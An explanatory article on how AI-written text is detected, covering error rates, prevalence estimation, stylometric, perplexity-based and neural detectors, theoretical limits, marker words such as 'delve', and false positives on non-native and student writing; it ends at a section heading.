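# How reliably AI-written text can be detected, and why marker words give only a minimum estimate of AI use

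## What detection tries to establish, and how its errors are counted

AI text detection means trying to determine from a text alone whether a language model helped produce it. A language model (LLM) is a program such as ChatGPT that generates and revises text. Teachers run detectors on essays, journals run them on manuscripts, and researchers run them on large archives of papers or web pages to measure how widely LLMs are used. In most of these cases, nobody kept a record of the writing process or nobody will share one, so the text is the only evidence of how it was produced.

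People ask two different questions about AI use in texts. A teacher wants to know whether a model helped to write a particular essay. A publisher may want to know what share of last year's ten thousand submissions had such help, and may not care which ones. The share of texts in a collection that are AI-assisted is called the prevalence, written β. Both questions first require a definition of "AI-written", which has no single meaning.

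### How much help makes a text AI-written?

AI use in writing ranges from light to heavy. In the lightest cases, an author writes a paragraph and asks a chatbot to fix the commas. With somewhat heavier use, the chatbot smooths the phrasing or translates a draft from Portuguese. With heavier use still, it rewrites and reorders the text or adds new detail. In the heaviest cases, someone types a one-line request and submits the output. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), written for scientific publishers, separates language correction, translation and drafting, and classes heavy rewriting as drafting. The association declined to define AI itself because opinions differ on whether a traditional spell-checker counts.

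A single scale of AI use from "light" to "heavy" is too simple. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that ideas, structure, wording and revision can each come from a different source. One writer might take an outline from a model and write every sentence, while another supplies the argument and rewrites each paragraph of the model's draft. Which text is more AI-written depends on which contributions one counts. *MixDetect* (2026) also scores rewording in two parts, measuring how much of the text the model changed and how strongly it changed those passages. A light polish of a whole essay and a thorough rewrite of one paragraph can have the same total.

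Researchers also define AI-generated text differently. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) compares some of their definitions. One covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which, read literally, includes an autocorrected email. Another requires the output to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, which would exclude a rambling chatbot answer.

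The rules that detectors help to enforce also change. Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, once exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from declaration, in a policy page titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its current *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* requires authors to declare it. An author who had a chatbot tidy a manuscript without declaring it would therefore break the current rule, though the old one allowed this. The publisher's August 2026 risk framework, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), classes polishing as low risk but calls for caution and disclosure when copy editing is extensive. The boundary between the two is a matter of judgement. Research-integrity specialists were still discussing the threshold for disclosure at a world conference in May 2026, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*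 (2026).

A newspaper dispute from August 2026 shows why it matters what detection tries to establish. The detector Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller 100% AI-generated (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *IdeaLens*). Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI (Welch, 2026, *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*). The newspaper's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, answered that what mattered was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" (quoted in Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*).

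The flag was right if "AI-written" means that a model produced wording in the piece, even if the 100% figure is open to question, but by Gigot's account it was wrong if the term means that the argument came from a model. His account is uncertain because the newspaper offered no drafts or chat logs, and a detector that Rajendhran and colleagues built to judge ideas instead of wording also flagged the op-ed. That detector's output is a prediction, so it cannot establish how Druckenmiller worked.

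"AI-assisted writing" is text that a language model drafted, rewrote, translated or polished, in whole or in part. This broad definition suits studies of how widely people use these tools, but it is a poor guide to misconduct because much of what it covers is allowed. The choice of definition also affects every error rate below. If a detector flags an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot then polished, the flag is correct under the broad definition, but the student can reasonably call it a false alarm if the rules permit polishing.

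### Two kinds of error and a threshold

A detector is a program that scores a single text for signs of AI writing, by measuring how predictable the words are or by comparing the text with labelled examples. To turn the score into a verdict, someone must choose a threshold, and the detector flags any text that scores above it.

A detector can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-written. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-written or AI-assisted texts that it fails to flag. The two rates have different denominators, and readers who lose track of this can misread claims about accuracy. For example, a false-positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags one in a hundred human-written texts, not that one in a hundred flags is wrong.

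Raising the threshold makes a detector wrongly flag fewer human texts but miss more AI texts, and lowering it does the reverse. As long as some human texts score higher than some AI texts, no threshold eliminates both errors. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate first, by running the detector on text known to be human and adjusting the threshold until it flags only the chosen share. Rajendhran and colleagues aim for 1%, while *Who Writes What* (2025) uses 5%. A detection rate means little without the matching false-positive rate, because a detector could catch all AI text by flagging everything.

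Some commercial detectors return three labels instead of two. GPTZero and Pangram, the detectors used in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), classify texts as "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". A detector's false-positive rate therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts "Mixed" as flagging a text as AI.

A result of "98% AI" may be an estimate of the fraction of AI-like sentences, a rank within a reference set, or a raw score rescaled to run from 0 to 100, as Schnell notes. Readers can easily mistake any of these for the probability that a model wrote the text. Calculating that probability requires additional information that the text doesn't contain.

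### What a flag is worth

The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on prevalence, the proportion of texts that are AI-written. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and 10% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. Of those 990 flags, 900 are correct, or about 91%.

If the same detector checks 10,000 essays of which only 1% are AI-written, it catches 90 of the 100 AI essays and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 90 of the 189 flags are correct, about 48%, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. In the first collection a flag was strong evidence, even though the detector's error rates were the same.

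This is Bayes' rule, the formula for turning "how often does AI text draw a flag?" into "how often does a flag mean AI text?". The share of flags that are correct is the predictive value of a flag:

predictive value = (0.90 × β) / (0.90 × β + 0.01 × (1 − β))

The first term in the denominator counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. When β is small, human texts are so much more common than AI texts that false flags on 1% of the human texts can outnumber correct flags on 90% of the AI texts. If a chatbot wrote half of a class's 10,000 essays, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct, but it would miss 500 of the 5,000 AI essays.

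To judge how likely a flag is to be correct, a teacher needs both the vendor's error rates and some idea of how common AI use is in that class for that kind of assignment. Even a detector with a good predictive value will wrongly flag many people if it checks enough essays. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) point out that a 1% false-positive rate applied to a million human-written essays yields 10,000 false flags.

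### Measuring a collection without judging its members

The detector that is wrong in more than half its flags can still measure the collection well. The overall share of flagged texts is a mixture of two rates:

observed flag rate = β × (rate in AI-assisted texts) + (1 − β) × (rate in human texts)

In the second collection, the observed rate was 189 in 10,000, or 1.89%. An analyst who knows that the detector flags 90% of AI texts and 1% of human ones can solve for β. Subtracting 1% from 1.89% and dividing by 0.89 gives 1%, the true prevalence. With 10,000 texts, chance would usually move that estimate by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, and with a million texts by about 0.03. The analyst can estimate the share of AI-written essays this way but still cannot say with any confidence which essays they are. Opinion pollsters use the same arithmetic when they have respondents toss a coin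 to conceal their individual answers.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of AI text in a collection without classifying individual documents. It treats the collection as a mix of human and AI text in unknown proportions and looks for the proportions that best explain the words in it.

A larger collection reduces only chance error. Suppose the detector flags 2% of human texts in this collection, but the analyst assumes 1%. The observed rate rises to 2.88%, and the same calculation gives a prevalence of 2.1%, about twice the true value. Adding more essays does not correct this error. At low prevalence, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on knowing how often the signal appears in human writing.

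The signal can be a single word instead of a detector's flag. A marker word is one that language models use more often than human authors do, such as "delve" or "underscore". Its document frequency, written q, is the share of documents that contain it at least once. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job application letters a year, and "underscore" appears in 20 of them in 2021 and 120 in 2025. Its document frequency has risen from 2% to 12%. A letter that uses the word five times still counts once, so heavy use by one applicant does not inflate the figure.

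Perhaps 20 of those 120 applicants would have written "underscore" anyway, and the employer can't tell which ones from the word alone, so rejecting all 120 would be unjust. But if the applicants and the jobs are much the same as before, something has changed in roughly 100 letters. The equation above applies here too, with "contains the word" in place of "draws a flag". The 2% is the baseline, written p_human, which is the document frequency the word would have had if no one had used language models. The frequency gap between 12% and 2% is used to make a minimum estimate of AI use. It is a minimum because the count misses letters that a chatbot wrote without the word "underscore".

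### Why older text stands in for human writing

Both methods need a baseline of human writing, but nobody can guarantee that text written after 2022 is free of AI help. Researchers therefore treat text from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November of that year. Before then, the general public had no comparably easy way to have a program draft an essay or rewrite an abstract. If a detector flags a 2019 abstract, researchers count the flag as a false positive. If "delve" appears in a small share of 2019 abstracts, they take that share as evidence of ordinary human usage.

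The assumption is not perfectly true, because some text on the web before 2022 was already generated by programs such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, treat that amount as negligible. They note that if it were not, early machine text would be counted as false positives, which would make the detector look less accurate than it is and lower later estimates of prevalence. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, acknowledge that writers had grammar and style tools such as Grammarly well before ChatGPT, but respond that these tools typically made small local edits and did not generate text. "Human-written" here therefore allows for the use of the software aids of the time.

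A text's date is reliable evidence that it predates chatbots only if the copy being studied hasn't changed since then. A web page published in 2019 may have been revised with a chatbot in 2024, so web researchers work from stored snapshots. Scientific papers are convenient because archives hold very large numbers of dated abstracts, in much the same genre, from before and after chatbots came into wide use.

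No such archive exists for AI-assisted writing. Researchers can use old text to measure how often a detector flags human writing as AI, and to set the baseline for a marker word, but not to measure how much AI text the detector misses or how often AI-assisted documents contain "underscore". For that, they usually have to make their own reference text by prompting a model. The result depends on the model and the prompt, and Geng and Poibeau suspect that detectors usually target the kind of text that the most common and direct prompts produce. An author who gives a model detailed notes and then works through repeated revisions of every paragraph with it may end up with quite different text.

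## How detectors score a single text

The main types of detector score a text by measuring different things. Stylometric classifiers count features of the writing. Likelihood methods use a language model to measure how predictable the words are. Neural classifiers learn which cues to use from large sets of labelled examples.

### Counting features of style

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. A stylometric classifier first turns the text into a list of numbers, such as the average sentence length, how much that length varies, the share of function words like "the" and "of", the range of vocabulary and how often particular grammatical constructions appear. It ignores everything else about the text, including its topic.

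It then weighs the numbers. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use 14 features and a standard method called logistic regression:

score = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄x₁₄)

Each x is one feature, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Each w is a weight, chosen during training to separate labelled human and AI texts as well as possible. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier uses only two features, with a weight of 1.5 for vocabulary range, −1 for variation in sentence length, and a w₀ of zero. A text one standard deviation above average in vocabulary range and one below average in sentence-length variation has a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.92. A text that is average on both features has a score of 0.5. Because Shan and colleagues train their classifier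 on equal numbers of human and AI texts, its scores can be read as probabilities only where about half the texts being checked are AI-written.

Grammar is one of the more informative things to count. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They asked six language models to continue the first passage in the same style, then compared each continuation with the human author's second passage on 66 features compiled by the linguist Douglas Biber.

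GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows", has two. GPT-4o also used nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, used the 66 features to predict which of the seven sources had produced each text. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for random guessing, and in most of its errors it confused two versions of the same model.

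The differences seem to come from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Versions of Llama 3 without this training used the features at close to human rates. A detector that relies on these features could therefore lose accuracy when a company changes how it trains its assistant.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one (Jabarian and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*). Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

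Shan and colleagues distinguished fully generated text from human text with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was only 0.80 when they compared human text edited by a model with untouched human text. The generated texts had a wide vocabulary and unusually even word use. Editing widened the vocabulary only slightly and made word use less even, and was mainly detectable through a higher share of function words. The signal may be weaker still in scientific prose, the main subject of the prevalence studies. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a regression on linguistic features reached an AUROC of 0.65. Light editing can still leave strong marks in other genres. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models making "minimal" edits to essays cut pronouns by 31–56%.

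### Measuring predictability

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one, usually a likely one. A likelihood method applies the same calculation to a finished text. For each token, it finds the probability that a model would have given that token after the words before it. The standard summary is perplexity:

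log perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Here L is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_L are their probabilities. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the log perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity under another language model, because both favour likely words.

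Perplexity alone makes a poor detector because it depends on a text's subject as well as on whether a person or a model wrote it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The passage was predictable given the request, but a detector receives only the passage. Because capybaras and astrophysics rarely appear together, its log perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. A perplexity threshold would therefore have classified it as human.

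Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by estimating how unpredictable a machine's text would be in the same context. It runs two closely related models over the text. At each position, it takes the tokens that one model considers likely and calculates how improbable they are, on average, under the other. The average over the whole text is the log cross-perplexity, and the score is a ratio:

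Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

An odd subject leaves many possible next words, which raises both the numerator and the denominator, so much of its effect cancels. The score therefore mostly measures whether the author chose likelier words than the context would lead one to expect. The capybara passage scored 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Low Binoculars scores indicate AI text, and 0.73 is well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the passage as AI-written.

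Binoculars needs no examples of the target model's output, and it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in its developers' tests. But human-written text can also be predictable. Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) points out that the Declaration of Independence is highly predictable to language models because it is in their training data. Some newer likelihood methods also use labelled examples. *AdaDetectGPT* learns from them how best to convert the token probabilities into a score.

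### Learning from labelled examples

A neural classifier learns its features during training instead of having people choose them. Pangram uses a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. The network takes in the text's tokens and outputs a score, and training adjusts its internal weights until its scores match the labels on known human and AI texts. The developers cannot easily tell which cues it has learned to use, so the choice of training examples matters a great deal.

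If the human examples were restaurant reviews and the AI examples were essays, the network could tell them apart by genre alone. Pangram's developers therefore generate an AI "mirror" of each human text. According to *DAMAGE* (2025), the mirror of a review is made by asking a model to write about the same business, with the same star rating and at the same length. ChatGPT tends to write more than people do when given the same prompt, so a detector trained on unmatched lengths tends to flag long human texts, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024).

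Most of these pairs are easy to tell apart, so the network soon stops learning from them. To find harder examples, Emi and Spero run a partly trained network over a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier. They collect the ones it wrongly flags as AI, generate mirrors of them and train again. Jabarian and Imas, who have no financial ties to the companies, found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages.

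GPTZero classifies individual sentences as well as whole documents, and its "mixed" label is easy to misread as evidence that a human and an AI each wrote part of the text. *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reproduces an earlier set of GPTZero's messages, in which a text with an AI percentage of 40–88 was "likely to be a mix of human and AI text". In a small test on cybersecurity texts in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Educational Content* (2025), GPTZero labelled 56 purely AI-written texts as mixed and only 3 as AI. It also labelled 15 purely human texts as mixed. In that version, at least, the label often reflected uncertainty about a text with a single source. GPTZero has since updated its detector repeatedly and says it can now distinguish fully generated text from human text that a model polished, so results for one version may not apply to the next.

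Other neural detectors estimate the amount of editing directly. *MixDetect* gave 99.5% of texts a higher score after AI editing with Grammarly, and its scores broadly followed the number of words changed. Shan and colleagues compared their 14 stylometric features with EditLens, another detector of this kind. EditLens was much better at separating edited text from human text (AUROC 0.97 against 0.80), while the stylometric features were better at separating edited text from fully generated text (0.98 against 0.85). Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.94 on the first task and 0.99 on the second, so the two methods were using partly different evidence.

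### A limit on every detector

People and models sometimes write the same things, which limits every detector, however it is designed. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) express this limit mathematically in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They treat human and AI writing as two sources, each of which produces any given text with some probability. They measure how far apart the sources are by the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts.

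An event can be any property that some texts have and others lack, such as containing the word "tapestry". Reinhart and colleagues found "tapestry" in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs. If 1% of comparable human texts contained it, the difference for that event would be 0.22, and TV would be at least that large. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

"The detector flags this text" is also an event. The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Applying this limit at every threshold and calculating the area under the resulting curve gives the bound:

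AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is poor. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

Nobody disputes the theorem, but it does not specify how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. TV cannot be measured for real prose because there are too many possible texts, so they used two substitutes. One used small networks trained on artificial text. The other compared web text with the output of GPT-2 models of increasing size, after reducing the vocabulary to five groups of tokens. TV fell with model size in both. However, grouping tokens can hide differences but not create them, so the GPT-2 figures give only a minimum for the true TV.

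Later evidence is mixed on whether text from larger models is harder to detect. Shan and colleagues' classifier was right 98.8% of the time on text from the smaller of two OpenAI models with downloadable weights, but only 79.5% of the time on text from the larger one. Reinhart and colleagues found that larger models were generally no closer to human style than smaller ones, and that instruction tuning moved models further from it. Companies train assistants to give answers people like, not to reproduce the full variety of human prose.

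Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. TV grows with the amount of text the detector receives. Suppose one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%. Their TV is 0.1 for a single toss, so one toss does little to identify the coin. After 100 tosses of each, the first coin will have more heads about 92% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is measured for a single sample. If a new model halves that TV, a detector needs about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

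The coin calculation assumes independent tosses of a single coin. Sentences in an essay share a topic and a style, so each new one adds less evidence than a fresh toss would, and Chakraborty and colleagues' version of the result for dependent sentences requires more text. An essay may also have two sources. If a student wrote the second half without help, reading it will not strengthen the evidence about the first. Schnell notes that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but its error may not fall to zero without further assumptions.

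Short texts are harder to classify because they give a detector less evidence. A platform can pool hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher with one paragraph has no more text to collect. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram largely kept its accuracy, while they judged GPTZero and another commercial detector, OriginalityAI, unsuitable. Sentence-by-sentence highlighting is also less reliable, because a 20-word sentence provides far less evidence than the essay around it.

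### When the training data supply the cues

Both sides of the theoretical debate discuss the best possible detector, which would use the exact probability of each source producing each text. Real classifiers learn only from training examples, and can pick up features of those examples that have little to do with AI. Pudasaini and colleagues tested for this with two public collections of labelled texts. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING is more varied and has shorter texts, including Wikipedia entries, Reddit posts and scientific papers. The researchers measured 38 stylometric features, kept the 30 most useful for each collection, and trained four kinds of classifier on one collection before testing them on both.

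The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI texts caught. A classifier called XGBoost scored 96.9 when trained and tested on PAN, but 67.2 on COLING. The other three classifiers fell from above 95 on PAN to between 74 and 77 on COLING.

F1 understates the drop. AI texts made up 63% of the 10,000 COLING test texts for which Pudasaini and colleagues give a breakdown, and a program that flagged every text in such a set would score 77. None of the classifiers trained on PAN did better than that on COLING. F1 also overstates how well training on COLING transfers. Classifiers trained on it scored 78 to 83 on PAN, but the best of them scored 80 on COLING itself while wrongly flagging 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the breakdown.

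To find out what the classifiers had learned, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. In the PAN model, the variety of parts of speech mattered most. In the COLING model, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a file-compression program could shrink the text. Among the texts this model classified correctly, the human ones had a median of 17 paragraphs and the AI ones a median of one. The model would therefore rate a human-written text as more likely to be AI if it had only one paragraph, as abstracts usually do.

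Several averages in the two collections even differ in opposite directions:

| Average per text (Pudasaini and colleagues) | PAN, human | PAN, AI | COLING, human | COLING, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in sentence length (words) | 14.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Discourse markers | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Modal verbs per 100 words | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

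In both collections, AI texts vary less in sentence length than human texts, though the gap is much smaller in COLING. The differences in the other three features reverse between the collections, so a rule learned from PAN would favor the wrong label in COLING. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with AI. For example, short texts repeat fewer words, and PAN's AI texts were about 120 words shorter than its human ones.

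Shan and colleagues found more stable results, with vocabulary range among the five most important features in 13 of 14 comparisons. However, they generated all their AI texts themselves with the same settings and varied only the genre and the model. PAN and COLING come from different organisers, who used different sources and prompts, so comparing them is closer to the conditions in which detectors are used.

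Detectors can also miss text from new models. Pudasaini and colleagues tested their best classifiers on models released after the PAN and COLING collections were complete. The classifier trained on PAN missed 23% of texts from GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those from Gemini 3 Pro, while the one trained on COLING missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts.

Some of the signal in the features does transfer to new data. When Pudasaini and colleagues combined the four classifiers trained on PAN and tested them on a third collection, the average F1 was 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the best single classifier. Broader training data may also help. Emi and Spero removed all email from the training set of Pangram's detector, and it still classified emails from the energy company Enron and AI-written counterparts with 98% accuracy. Pangram ran this test itself, and its developers generated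 the AI emails.

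## When human writing is flagged as AI-written

A reviewer who concludes that a chatbot wrote a manuscript because it contains "delve" is using a single word as a detector. Single-word detectors produce false positives, as all detectors do, and the rate depends heavily on the word.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, measured how common such words are in research articles. They obtained the full texts of 1.25 million articles that MDPI, a publisher with journals in most areas of science, published between 2021 and 2025. After removing references and appendices, they searched every article for 80 terms. Most of the terms came from earlier studies of marker words, and ChatGPT and Gemini suggested a few more. The figure for each year is the term's document frequency, and the baseline year is 2021. For each term they calculated:

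p(LLM|term) = (p₂₀₂₅ − p₂₀₂₁) / p₂₀₂₅

The formula divides the frequency gap by the 2025 frequency, which gives the gap as a share of the 2025 articles that contain the term. "Underscores" rose from 0.8% of articles to 22.8%, a gap of 22 percentage points, so the result is 0.97. If authors' use of language models caused the whole rise, 97% of the 2025 articles with "underscores" contain it because of a model, and the other 3% would have contained it anyway.

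| Word | Share of articles, 2021 | Share of articles, 2025 | p(LLM given the term) | 2025 articles that would have contained it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| underscores | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.97 | about 2,100 of 60,000 |
| delve | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.78 | about 1,200 of 5,600 |
| crucial | 29.8% | 60.6% | 0.51 | about 79,000 of 160,000 |

The probabilities come from unrounded frequencies, and the last column applies them to the 264,835 articles from 2025.

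The 2021 column gives the false-positive rate of each one-word rule. A reviewer who treated "crucial" as proof of AI use in 2021 would have flagged 29.8% of articles, almost all of them wrongly. In 2025, about half of the flags would still be wrong. With "delve", more than one in five would be wrong. "Underscores" is the best of the three, but at one publisher in one year, a reviewer who rejected every article containing it would have penalised about 2,100 articles whose authors would have used the word without AI help.

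These values hold only if language models alone made the words more common. Thelwall and Kousha acknowledge that vocabulary also changes for other reasons, such as new research topics. Such changes affect the value less if the word used to be rare. If "underscores" would have doubled to 1.6% without chatbots, its value would fall only to 0.93. If "crucial" would have risen to 40%, its value would fall from 0.51 to 0.34. For "thus", which became less common, the formula gives −0.11, which cannot be a probability.

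Even where the assumption holds, 0.97 is an average over MDPI's articles, so it does not apply to an author who was already using "underscores" in every paper in 2015. A model may also have added the word while translating or polishing a draft, which Thelwall and Kousha consider a welcome use. So although the word is good evidence that a model influenced the wording of a typical article, it is much weaker evidence that a particular author broke a rule.

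### The TOEFL essays of 2023

Early detectors could wrongly flag far more human writing than a search for the word "underscores" would. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones.

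At least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the TOEFL essays, or 98%. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) misreports this as the rate for a single detector, but it applies only when someone runs each essay through all seven and trusts any flag. Requiring all seven to agree is safer, but they still wrongly flagged 18 essays together. That number would have been at most three if their errors had been independent, so the detectors seem to have relied on similar cues.

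One shared cue was probably perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary and more familiar constructions, which makes their prose easier to predict. Liang and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference in the abstracts of 1,574 machine-learning papers from just before ChatGPT's release, with authors based in countries where English is not the native language writing more predictably.

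To test this explanation, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell to 11.6%, according to the published figures Schnell gives. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The 57% is not a clean false-positive rate, because those essays had become AI-assisted and the detectors may have picked up on ChatGPT's edits. But ChatGPT had also edited the TOEFL essays, yet the detectors flagged them less often, so word choice must have driven many of the original flags.

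The study was a small pilot, and its two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as native language. Most of its detectors were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019, so its 61.3% figure should not be quoted as the error rate of a current product.

Later evidence makes the bias look less general. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, replied that its detector made significantly more errors on non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Schnell describes detectors that Jiang and colleagues built for essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. The detectors used perplexity among other features, and the researchers found no disadvantage for non-native writers. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that the difference in predictability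 is reversed in Czech, where essays by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers. Perplexity can therefore be a usable cue if developers set the threshold using texts by people who write like those the detector will judge.

### Near-zero rates on English prose

The lowest false-positive rates come from commercial detectors on English text. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages, OriginalityAI 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Lowering Pangram's threshold to 0.1 raised its rate to 0.1%. GPTZero's rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, presumably because it gives few human texts a score between those two values.

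Finding no flags in 1,992 human-written passages does not prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.15%, a sample of that size would still contain no flags about one time in twenty. The collection also has no student essays or research papers, which are the writing that teachers and journals most want to check. About half of it is excerpts from old novels, and the rest is news, blogs, reviews and résumés.

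Other researchers have tested Pangram and GPTZero on different text with similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, collected 495 passages from before 2022 by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The June 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from a public benchmark. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the same two detectors flagged 0% of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but often flagged abstracts after light AI editing. In a larger test by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from their control period, while a free detector flagged 1,593.

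Essays that people submitted in earnest are a harder test than published prose. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. The deadline for the 2022 cycle fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treat every flag from 2020 to 2022 as false. They counted the flags in several ways:

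| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest yearly rates. An admissions office that treated Pangram's "Mixed" label as evidence of AI use would have suspected nearly 12% of applicants in 2022, compared with 0.5% if it had counted only the "AI" label.

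The rates in the right-hand column are higher because each applicant submitted several essays and so had several chances of a false flag. In 2022, Pangram's "AI" and "Mixed" labels together covered about 14 essays for every 100 applicants, spread over about 12 applicants, so the flags did not come mainly from a small group with an unusually machine-like style. The researchers also found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. This is the most direct sign that the 2023 result no longer holds for the best detectors, at least for applicants to one selective program.

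Stray text can change a verdict too. The researchers removed headers, essay prompts and formatting codes from the essay files before their main analysis. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Some of those essays may have been AI-assisted, but the applicants' own words were the same before and after. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation warns about errors from extracting text from PDFs and lists reference sections as unsuitable for the detector. A teacher who uploads an entire assignment file may also be testing its headers, prompt and reference list.

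### Why other tests find far higher rates

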